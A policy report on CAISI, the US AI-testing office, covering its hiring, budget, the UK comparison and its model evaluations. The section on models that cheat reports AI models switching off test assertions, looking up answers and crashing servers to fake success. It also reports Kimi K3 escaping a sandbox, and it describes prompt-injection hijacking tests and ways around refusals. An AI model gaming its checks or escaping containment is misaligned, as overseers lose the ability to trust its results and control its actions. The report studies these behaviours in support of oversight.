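| AI research scientist | 3 | 2 | – |
| Research engineer or scientist | 2 | 2 | – |
| AI evaluations scientist | 3 | 2 | – |
| Senior cyber offense specialist | 1 | 1 | – |
| Member of technical staff | 1 | 1 | – |
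| Computer scientist | 2 | 1 | – |
| IT specialist | 2 | 1 | – |
| Data scientist | 2 | – | – |
| Physical scientist | 2 | – | – |
| Standards architect, program manager, management analyst | 3 | – | – |
| Administrative and technical support | – | – | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 10 | 3 |

OpenAI and Anthropic also use the title "member of technical staff" for many of their researchers and engineers, so NIST evidently wants to recruit the same candidates. Only two of the posts are for cyberattack specialists. None of the titles mentions biology or chemistry, although NIST cites biological and chemical threats as a reason for the increase. CAISI could still hire a biologist as a research scientist, or rely on other agencies for that expertise.

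NIST counts the 34 posts as 25 FTE in the first year because it cannot fill them all on the first day. It assumes a 25% "lapse", meaning each post stays empty for three months on average. Three-quarters of 34 is 25.5, which NIST rounds down. The lapse also reduces salaries from $4.95 million to $3.71 million, and benefits raise the total to about $5.1 million. In the second year there is no lapse, so the same people cost about $6.8 million with benefits at the same rate. If CAISI's appropriation stayed at $27 million, the extra $1.7 million would have to come from computing, contracts or equipment.

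The first-year estimate also assumes that the money arrives on time. NIST does not publish how long CAISI takes to hire. Government Executive, which published DiMolfetta's *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (2026), reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, took about 103 days on average to fill its most important posts in FY2024. If Congress passes full-year funding on 19 March 2027, when the House's proposed stopgap would expire, and NIST begins recruiting that day and hires at the GAO's pace, the new staff would start around 30 June. They would work for a quarter of the fiscal year, so the 34 posts would amount to about 9 FTE instead of 25. NIST could save some time by advertising early and making offers conditional on the money.

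### Federal pay and the companies' pay

NIST has its own pay system, which groups the grades of the ordinary federal scale into broad bands. The figures of $143,913 and $169,279 are planning averages, each applied to every post in a band, so individual offers could differ. The highest salary on the ordinary federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. IFP argues that CAISI's scientists and engineers need at least the top grade on that scale, and that senior researchers and team leaders need more.

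AI companies pay far more. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised base salaries of $300,000 or more for research engineers, plus shares that can be worth more than the salary. A base salary of $300,000 is about twice the lower of NIST's two technical salaries and nearly 1.8 times the higher one.

NIST can pay above the ordinary maximum in a few cases. IFP points to two categories for senior scientists and other senior specialists, ST and SL, with salaries capped at $225,700 in 2025. It also suggests the excepted service, which covers jobs that agencies can fill without the usual competitive procedure. These routes could bring in a few experienced people, but even the ST and SL cap is about $75,000 below a $300,000 offer.

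CAISI can also borrow staff from other federal agencies and, for a limited period under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. Companies cannot lend staff under the act, so CAISI cannot use it to borrow an engineer from OpenAI. An earlier NIST recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, also offered places for guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits. IFP considers borrowed staff a stopgap that would not be enough for even a minimal version of CAISI.

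Some people accept the lower pay. Xander Davies, who studied computer science at Harvard, joined the British institute's red team instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A government tester can work on models from several competing companies before their release, which no single developer can offer. Researchers are also attracted by the chance to publish, which the British institute lists as a benefit in its job advertisements. CAISI has been less able to offer this since June 2026, when the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments.

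### Hiring rules, clearances and conflicts of interest

Most federal jobs belong to the competitive service, in which agencies must advertise openly and rank applicants by fixed rules. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, blames these rules for much of the delay in hiring. It says they were meant to prevent favoritism but now mainly stall recruitment. It also argues that strong legal protections against dismissal make managers reluctant to hire anyone they might not be able to remove.

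That second argument doesn't fit CAISI well. The department dropped one director within days, the next left after three months, and the office has changed its name twice since June 2025. A candidate comparing offers has more reason to fear that the job will disappear than to expect it to be permanent. Faster hiring rules would help CAISI only if candidates still wanted the jobs.

CAISI staff must also be US citizens and generally have to work in person at one of its two sites, in Washington and San Francisco. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and the citizenship rule excludes them at any salary. The San Francisco office lets CAISI recruit engineers without asking them to move across the country, but it also puts CAISI in direct competition with the companies that pay most.

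Staff who work with the intelligence agencies also need a security clearance, for which investigators examine their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. CISA, the Homeland Security agency that is helping to design the classified benchmarks, shows how this can delay hiring. In September 2026 it had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, its acting director told DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff the year before, so it had money and vacancies but could not fill the posts quickly. CAISI's unclassified testing should need fewer clearances, but staff without clearance can't see the classified benchmarks or discuss the results.

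Conflict-of-interest law complicates moves from AI companies into government. Federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their financial interests. A researcher who holds shares in Anthropic would usually have to sell them, get a waiver or avoid work affecting the company. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and they may be most of the researcher's wealth. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials for a year from matters involving a former employer if their impartiality would be in doubt, unless the agency gives permission.

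These rules make sense for an office that judges rival companies' products, but in a small office they can exclude the person who knows the most about the model being tested. If one of five cyber testers came from OpenAI and had to sit out the evaluation of the company's next model, the team would lose a fifth of its capacity for that evaluation.

By 30 September 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, NIST's careers page listed all six CAISI teams as "not hiring at this time". The only opening was a research fellowship through the National Academies, in the applied systems team. NIST gave no reason. The lack of funding for the FY2027 posts could explain it, as could the lack of a permanent director.

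### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began in 2023 to give the government its own technical understanding of advanced AI, much the same purpose as CAISI's. It tests models before and after release, looks for ways around their safeguards, and funds research on making them safer. DSIT, the science department that housed it until 2026, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and reached access agreements with the main developers.

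| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in FY2026 | £66 million, about $88 million |
| Staff | About 30 (estimate) | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff |
| Technical pay | About $144,000 to $169,000 in the requested posts | £65,000 to £145,000, about $87,000 to $194,000 |
| Nationality | US citizens only | Open to any nationality for many roles |
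| Recruitment in September 2026 | Closed in all six teams | Open for red-teaming and biology roles |
| Place in government | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Part of the Cabinet Office |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |

The British institute does not pay much more per person than CAISI would. An advertisement for the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, with a deadline of 30 September 2026, lists salaries up to £145,000 (about $194,000), almost exactly the maximum on the ordinary American scale. NIST's two technical salaries fall in the middle of the British range. Engineers earn less in London than in San Francisco, so the same salary is a better offer in London, but Google DeepMind is based there and competes for the same people.

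Britain reaches these salaries by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base pay of £74,605. This lets the institute pay machine-learning specialists more without raising pay for everyone else of the same rank. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to base pay, so an extra pound of allowance costs the government less than an extra pound of base pay.

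The AI Security Institute can also draw on a wider pool of applicants. For the red-team job, it required only a criminal record check and the basic security check, though it strongly preferred people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. It encouraged applicants of any nationality. The rules are tighter for the most sensitive work. For one *Research Scientist* post in chemistry and biology, the institute required Developed Vetting, a much more intrusive clearance, and restricted eligibility by nationality.

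Britain's AI Security Institute also has an advantage in computing, with priority access to national supercomputing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion (about $2 billion). That figure is the value of machines it shares with other researchers, not part of its annual budget. NIST's request for CAISI contains nothing on that scale, and its largest equipment item is $1.8 million.

The institute is also subject to political change. In 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* presents the move as part of putting AI strategy at the center of government. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that any such reorganization takes a year and that "12 months is an eternity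 in AI".

Its leadership changed too. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was interim director in mid-2026. Jade Leung, previously chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The British institute's leadership was therefore hardly more stable than CAISI's in the second half of 2026, but the institute kept advertising jobs through the reorganization, including a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* post that closed on 6 September.

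Both offices depend on developers' consent, but Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported some privately. No law required the companies to let the British testers in, so legal power alone cannot explain the difference between the two offices. The British team's size and its practice of sending developers findings they can use are more likely reasons.

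### Is CAISI's budget one-eighth of Britain's?

The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that CAISI's $10 million a year was "about one-eighth" of its British counterpart's budget. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*, from July 2026, converted £500 million to about $669 million, or $1.338 to the pound. At that rate, the British institute's £66 million is worth $88.3 million. The ratio between the two budgets depends on which figure is used for CAISI.

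| CAISI funding | Amount | UK budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum set by Congress for FY2026 | $10 million | 8.8 |
| NIST's figure for its existing base | $11 million | 8.0 |
| FY2026 funding with the modernization loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| President's request for FY2027 | $27 million | 3.3 |

The Associated Press figure of one-eighth is about right. NIST's $11 million gives exactly that ratio, while the Associated Press's own $10 million gives a ratio closer to one-ninth. Transformer's statement that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding is also correct, because it counts the loan as part of CAISI's funding. That loan ends with FY2026, so the larger multiples apply for FY2027 unless Congress approves an increase. Any comparison for a single year is slightly approximate, because the British financial year runs from April to March and the American one from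 October to September.

The gap may soon widen. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, without saying over how many years. If spread over three years, the money would add £40 million a year and bring the annual budget to £106 million (about $142 million), which is 14 times CAISI's current $10 million and over five times the $27 million in the president's request.

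IFP also compares the two budgets as shares of government spending. To match Britain's share, the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on its testing office. The comparison shows that Britain gives the work a much higher priority, but it is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model takes about as many people in a large country as in a small one.

### Which shortages would money cure?

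More money would most directly fix the shortage of posts. CAISI cannot hire beyond its budget, and the requested increase would double its staff. The increase would also pay for somewhat higher salaries. Raising the salaries for all 30 scientific and technical posts in the request to the $195,200 maximum would cost about $1.3 million a year before benefits, less than 5% of the $27 million. Raising them to $300,000 would cost $4.4 million more than NIST has planned, and the increase could cover that too if NIST spent less on contracts and equipment.

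NIST could make more use of its senior scientific posts under current pay law, but it would probably need permission from Congress to pay a team of 30 people $300,000 each. The British allowance suggests that CAISI might not have to pay that much, since the British institute built a much larger team with maximum pay of about $194,000. The same maximum would appeal less to candidates in San Francisco than in London, so CAISI would still lose some people to the companies.

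A larger appropriation for CAISI would not remove the limits that clearances, conflict-of-interest rules and the citizenship requirement place on hiring. CAISI still could not employ a foreign researcher or let a recruit from Anthropic keep shares while testing Claude. More investigators could shorten the wait for clearance, but another agency would have to pay for them. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists also expects the Commerce Department, which is involved in nearly two-fifths of the AI Action Plan's recommendations, to face "immense institutional challenges" in carrying out its part.

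The lack of a director probably does more harm than the salary gap, and it costs almost nothing to fix. A new director would decide which 34 people to hire, and good candidates will want to know who the director is before they leave a company for a lower salary. The administration could appoint one without waiting for Congress. Until it does, Raman, who already has an agency to run, would have to double the size of a second office if Congress appropriated more money.

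Job security is harder to offer. CAISI has no statute of its own, and Transformer argues that writing it into law would provide stability that might attract more talent. The House bill that authorizes $20 million a year would do this, making the office difficult to abolish and giving recruits some assurance that it would survive the next election. But establishing an office in law does not by itself protect its leader, because presidents and cabinet secretaries can generally dismiss such officials unless Congress restricts that power.

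## What has CAISI tested, and what has gone undone?

CAISI has published evaluations of two American models, both in 2024, and of a handful of Chinese ones since. It has tested many more. In June 2026, *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (The Standing, 2026) put the number of published evaluations at more than 40, but NIST's list of CAISI's publications has far fewer. The figure probably refers to completed evaluations, which is how AI Law Wiki (2026) describes the tally in CAISI's May announcement of new testing agreements. If so, CAISI has published fewer than one in five of the evaluations it has completed.

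| Model | Developer | What CAISI tested | Timing | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Cyber, biology, software development, safeguards | Before release, with the UK | Published November 2024 |
| o1 | OpenAI | Cyber, biology, software development | Before release, with the UK | Published December 2024 |
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | Capability, security, propaganda | After release | Published September 2025 |
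| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | General capability | After release, November 2025 | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | General capability | After release, April 2026 | Published May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | General capability, cyber, hijacking, safeguards | After release | Published 17 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Cyber | After release but before the weights came out, with the UK | Published 23 July 2026 |
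| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Cyber | After release | Published 17 September 2026 |
| Other American models | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | National security risks | Before and after release | Not published |

Every model CAISI has reported on since it took that name in June 2025 is Chinese and open-weight. The US government has therefore published more about Z.ai's products than about OpenAI's. Since 2024, most published results for American models have appeared as comparisons in the reports on Chinese models.

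### GLM-5.2

The most detailed recent report is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented cloud servers with high-end Nvidia chips, using the settings Z.ai recommends. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 nine sets of tasks and compared it with three American models and one Chinese one. Two of the sets test hacking. In ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, the model gets a flawed version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that repairs the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 flaws and scores attacks on 16 levels, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes. CTF-Archive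 consists of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

The scores below are percentages.

| Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | – |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
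| PortBench (programming, private) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming, public) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| Three sets of school mathematics | 95.5–98.6 | 95.0–99.5 | 95.7–97.3 | 96.4–100 | 95.7–97.1 |

All five models score 95% or more on every set of mathematics problems, so those problems are no longer useful for comparing them. PortBench is much more useful. CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so no developer can have trained a model on the answers. The model rewrites a small program in another programming language, and CAISI runs hidden tests on the result. GLM-5.2 scored well below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

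To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a statistical method from school testing called item response theory. It assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks and put them on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model rated 400 points above a task's difficulty would therefore solve it about 91% of the time (odds of ten to one). On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. When CAISI fitted cyber tasks separately, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

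The method is simple and lets CAISI compare models that have not all taken the same tests. But it reduces a model's performance to a single number, which hides how that performance varies by task. GLM-5.2, for example, is close to the best models at science questions but far behind them at long programming tasks.

CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could misuse or take over GLM-5.2. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, with four malicious goals and three hiding places, and none worked on GLM-5.2. A program that searches for new attacks was more successful. CAISI ran it five times, on one goal and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American models.

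The safeguards were weaker than they first appeared. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI tried well-known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI acknowledges several limits. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the safeguard results show only the minimum a determined user could get from it. The biology test records whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. For the main benchmarks, CAISI reports margins of error but not the number of repeated runs. The report doesn't test whether the model helps with chemical weapons and includes no uplift study, so it doesn't establish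 how much the model would help someone trying to cause harm.

### Kimi K3

CAISI and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and four days before the company was due to publish the weights. The assessment covers only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted the testers to a small selection of tests.

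One benchmark was again ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models did so in an average of 20.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which the two institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (the word fragments that models read and write). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once, while the two strongest American models had done so six and seven times.

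The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it has been given a way in. They noted that the exercise is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers made sure that a path to the end exists. Their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 is less certain than their ratings for other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

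CAISI's own assessment gave GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment gave 24%. Neither report explains the difference, though the testers may have changed the set-up or averaged more runs. A gap of two or three points between reports is weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September, 34 days after Z.ai released the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

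### Models that cheat

Hacking and programming tests usually let the model act as an agent, which means it can run code, use tools and respond to what happens. This also gives it ways to pass a test without doing what the testers intended. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, two CAISI researchers, built an AI tool to search the office's old test logs for such cases.

CAISI found that models cheated on its tests in two ways. Sometimes a model obtained the answer, for instance by finding a published walkthrough of a hacking puzzle online or by installing a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair. In other cases it fooled the automatic scoring. One programming test checks the model's work with lines of code called assertions, and some models switched them off. On an internal hacking test, models crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting a particular flaw,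 as the task required, and the scoring program counted that as a success.

| Test | How models cheated | Share of all logs with a false success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Looked up answers online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Looked up or installed newer code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Switched off checks | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (hacking) | Crashed the server | At least 4.8% |

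Most of these rates are too small to matter, but 4.8% is large enough to matter. If a model appeared to solve 20% of the tasks in that hacking test, almost a quarter of its successes could be false. The error would also vary between models, because some cheat more than others, and a model could look dangerous only because it cheated. All the rates are minimums, since the search tool may have missed some cases.

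Checking for cheating adds a lot of work. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, each of the four models that took ExploitBench could send up to 300 messages on each of 41 tasks, for a total of up to 49,200 messages in a single run of one benchmark. At ten seconds a message, one person would need more than three working weeks to read them. CAISI says that spot checks are not enough to catch rare behavior and recommends AI tools that read the logs first. People still have to confirm what the tools find, close the loophole and, if it affected the scores, run the test again on every model in the comparison.

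Preventing cheating can be harder than detecting it. Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up answers, but it can make the test less realistic, and the barriers can fail. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and reached the open internet during an outside group's evaluation, according to a letter by Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. Khanna (2026) quotes the researcher who reported the escape as saying the model pursues a goal "by any means necessary".

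### The Action Plan's assignments

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI 17 assignments, and NIST as a whole more than 25. In March 2026, NIST showed its advisory committee slides that match the main assignments with work done or planned (NIST 2026). The last column below is based on NIST's list of CAISI's publications up to December. That list is incomplete (it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation), so a document missing from it may still exist.

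| Assignment | Position in March 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain national security evaluations | CAISI chairs a task force of six agencies and tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks | Published results on cyber ability and on safeguards, none on chemical weapons |
| Study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and publish "as appropriate" | Done for DeepSeek | Absent from the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports |
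| Help federal agencies run their own evaluations | Draft guidelines open for comment | No final version listed |
| Develop the science of measuring AI | Papers on statistics, monitoring, cheating and hijacking | Draft guide to uplift studies open for comment |
| Set security standards for AI data centers | Workshop and gap analysis planned | No standard listed |

NIST also told the committee to expect guidelines on securing AI agents and advice to developers on preventing distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of theirs. Neither is on the December list. Most of the Action Plan's assignments have no deadlines, so these documents are late only relative to what NIST said was coming next. Two other documents, on uplift and on handling incidents during training, appeared in the meantime, though the slides had not listed them among the upcoming guidelines.

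Later orders have added little to CAISI's workload, since the June 2026 order left it out of the classified testing.

### The pause in publication

Amrith Ramkumar first reported in the Wall Street Journal on 9 June 2026 (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*) that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the June order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts the Journal's report, which cited unnamed sources. The Standing named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. In May, the Commerce Department had already removed the section of its website on CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer noted that the department gave no explanation.

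The pause was shorter or narrower than many accounts suggest. In November, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by ABC News that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". But by then CAISI had released three model assessments since the June directive. The first, on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, came out on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story (CAISI, 2026). Either the officials lifted the pause for Chinese models or they never meant it to cover them. It may still apply to reports on American models, but CAISI had not published one since 2024 anyway.

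Security is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, but it doesn't explain the pattern very well. A detailed report on what a model can do to a bank's network is also useful to criminals, and scores on the government's own tests could reveal where it draws the line between acceptable and dangerous. Yet CAISI's GLM-5.2 report in July included hacking scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that only selected partners could use at first, tested with its outer safeguards switched off. If those scores were safe to publish there, a separate report on Mythos Preview could have included them too.

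Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026) he supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

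On 13 August, Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask why reports had been blocked, why the agreements had been removed from the website and why CAISI's two directors had left. He also asked how the department would deal with risks from Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent director, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He wanted answers by 1 September.

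Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand had written to the White House earlier that month about its limits on access to American models, as MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) reported. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) gave the administration 30 days to send an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. It also called for a framework in law. The letter concerns the rules for companies more than CAISI's reports. In November the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the office.

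### Why the work is missing

The lack of reports on American models is due mainly to secrecy, not to a lack of money. CAISI has tested these models, and it had good access. For the GLM-5.2 comparisons, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their usual filters. But its agreements with developers provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results", according to NIST's March slides, and the White House imposed further secrecy with the June directive. The lack of reports is also partly a matter of policy, because the Action Plan's request that CAISI publish evaluations refers only to Chinese models. The 2024 reports show that developers will sometimes accept publication.

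The missing propaganda findings are harder to explain. CAISI already had a method, which it had used on DeepSeek, and a direct instruction in the president's plan. It also had time to give GLM-5.2 three sets of mathematics problems that every leading model can solve. A list of political questions would hardly have taken more work. This suggests that somebody decided to drop the subject, or at least not to publish the results, but no official has said so. Alternatively, a small team might have put hacking first because it was more urgent. That is plausible for the quick Kimi K3 assessment, but less so for the long report on GLM-5.2.

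Staff and computing power probably matter more for speed. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish the results, by which time the weights had been available for a month. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week, but two institutes worked on it and it covered much less. With more people, CAISI could run hacking, biology and safeguard tests at the same time instead of choosing between speed and breadth. The nine-day delay in publishing the GLM-5.2 assessment presumably came from review, since the testing was already finished.

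The guidelines are slow for similar reasons. The same 30 or so people write them, run the tests and answer the comments. When CAISI asked the public about agent security, it received about 400 submissions. In March NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, which suggests that it saw staffing as a bottleneck. The change of directors probably added to the delay. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

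According to NIST's slides, CAISI and its partner agencies assess models for chemical and biological risks, but CAISI has published too little for Congress to tell how much testing they have done. They may have tested thoroughly and kept the results secret, which would be sensible for anything that resembles instructions for making a weapon. Or they may have done very little, because proper uplift studies need laboratories, volunteers and months of work. In that case, more money would help a great deal.

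## What does it cost to evaluate a frontier model?

Running a frontier model through a single agent benchmark once usually costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. A thorough evaluation costs far more because it includes many benchmarks, repeated attempts, new test questions, expert staff and sometimes a trial with human volunteers. One such trial cost $1.9 million. CAISI does not publish what it spends on each model. NIST's forecasts for FY2027 imply about $2.75 million per published report, but that money also pays for a lot of other work. Based on published costs, testing every major release for a year would cost an estimated $6 million to $63 million, depending mostly on how much staff time each model gets.

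### Running the model

Developers charge for model use by the token, so the cost of running a benchmark is the number of tasks, times the attempts per task, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. Agent tests are expensive because the model may take dozens of steps on one task, and every step uses more tokens. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on making such tests cheaper, puts one pass through the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars. Running a version of the benchmark that includes images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models.

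The price per token can matter more than the number of tokens. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on earth science and natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, even though the DeepSeek model used more than twice as many tokens per task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects costs for many other benchmarks, some of which also require the model to train smaller models on rented chips.

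| Benchmark | What the model does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in software | Several hundred dollars |
| GAIA | Answers questions using tools | $8 to $2,829 |
| EarthVerse | Works on earth science problems | $43 to $3,272 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

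In PaperBench, running the model under test costs about $400 in tokens per paper, and grading each attempt with a second model costs $66. Both figures are for older OpenAI models.

A single run is weak evidence because the same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. On one customer-service benchmark, a success rate of 60% on a single run can fall to 25% if the model has to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000.

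Evaluators can save money by shortening tests, but this works best on simple ones. Researchers can cut a question-and-answer benchmark to a hundredth of its size and still rank the models in nearly the same order. They can shrink agent benchmarks by a factor of only about 2 to 3.5 at best. A correct ranking is also less useful to a government than to a customer. CAISI needs to know whether a model can do the most dangerous tasks at all, and a shortened test could easily leave those out.

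### Getting the model's best performance

A model can also fail a task because the tester stopped it too soon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular both raised the limits on their private hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when its limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A few of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt.

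These costs look low compared with EarthVerse's, given how many tokens the models used. EarthVerse applies one list price to every token. But in a long hacking attempt, most tokens are material the model rereads at each step, and developers usually charge much less for those.

The success rate in AISI's tests rose by roughly the same amount each time the token limit doubled, so each further gain cost about twice as much as the one before. The institute gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a difference that could decide whether the model counts as dangerous. At that rate of about five percentage points per doubling, reaching 35% would take nearly 100 million tokens per attempt.

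Larger token limits raise scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models five attempts at each task on seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large limit added 0.3 points. An evaluator has to pay for the long runs at least once to find out which tests need them.

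One attempt at a very long task can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. One attempt lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 almost perfectly rebuilt a bioinformatics program in 14 hours for $251, work that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Epoch AI's public leaderboard uses 30 such tasks with three attempts at each. Those 90 attempts would cost about $23,000 at $251 each, or $234,000 at $2,600 each.

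Staff time adds to these costs. Staff have to choose the tools and instructions the model gets, and in one comparison of agent set-ups, that choice alone changed the cost of identical tasks by a factor of up to 33. It also affects the score, so testers have to try several set-ups before they can say that a model can't do something.

### Building new tests

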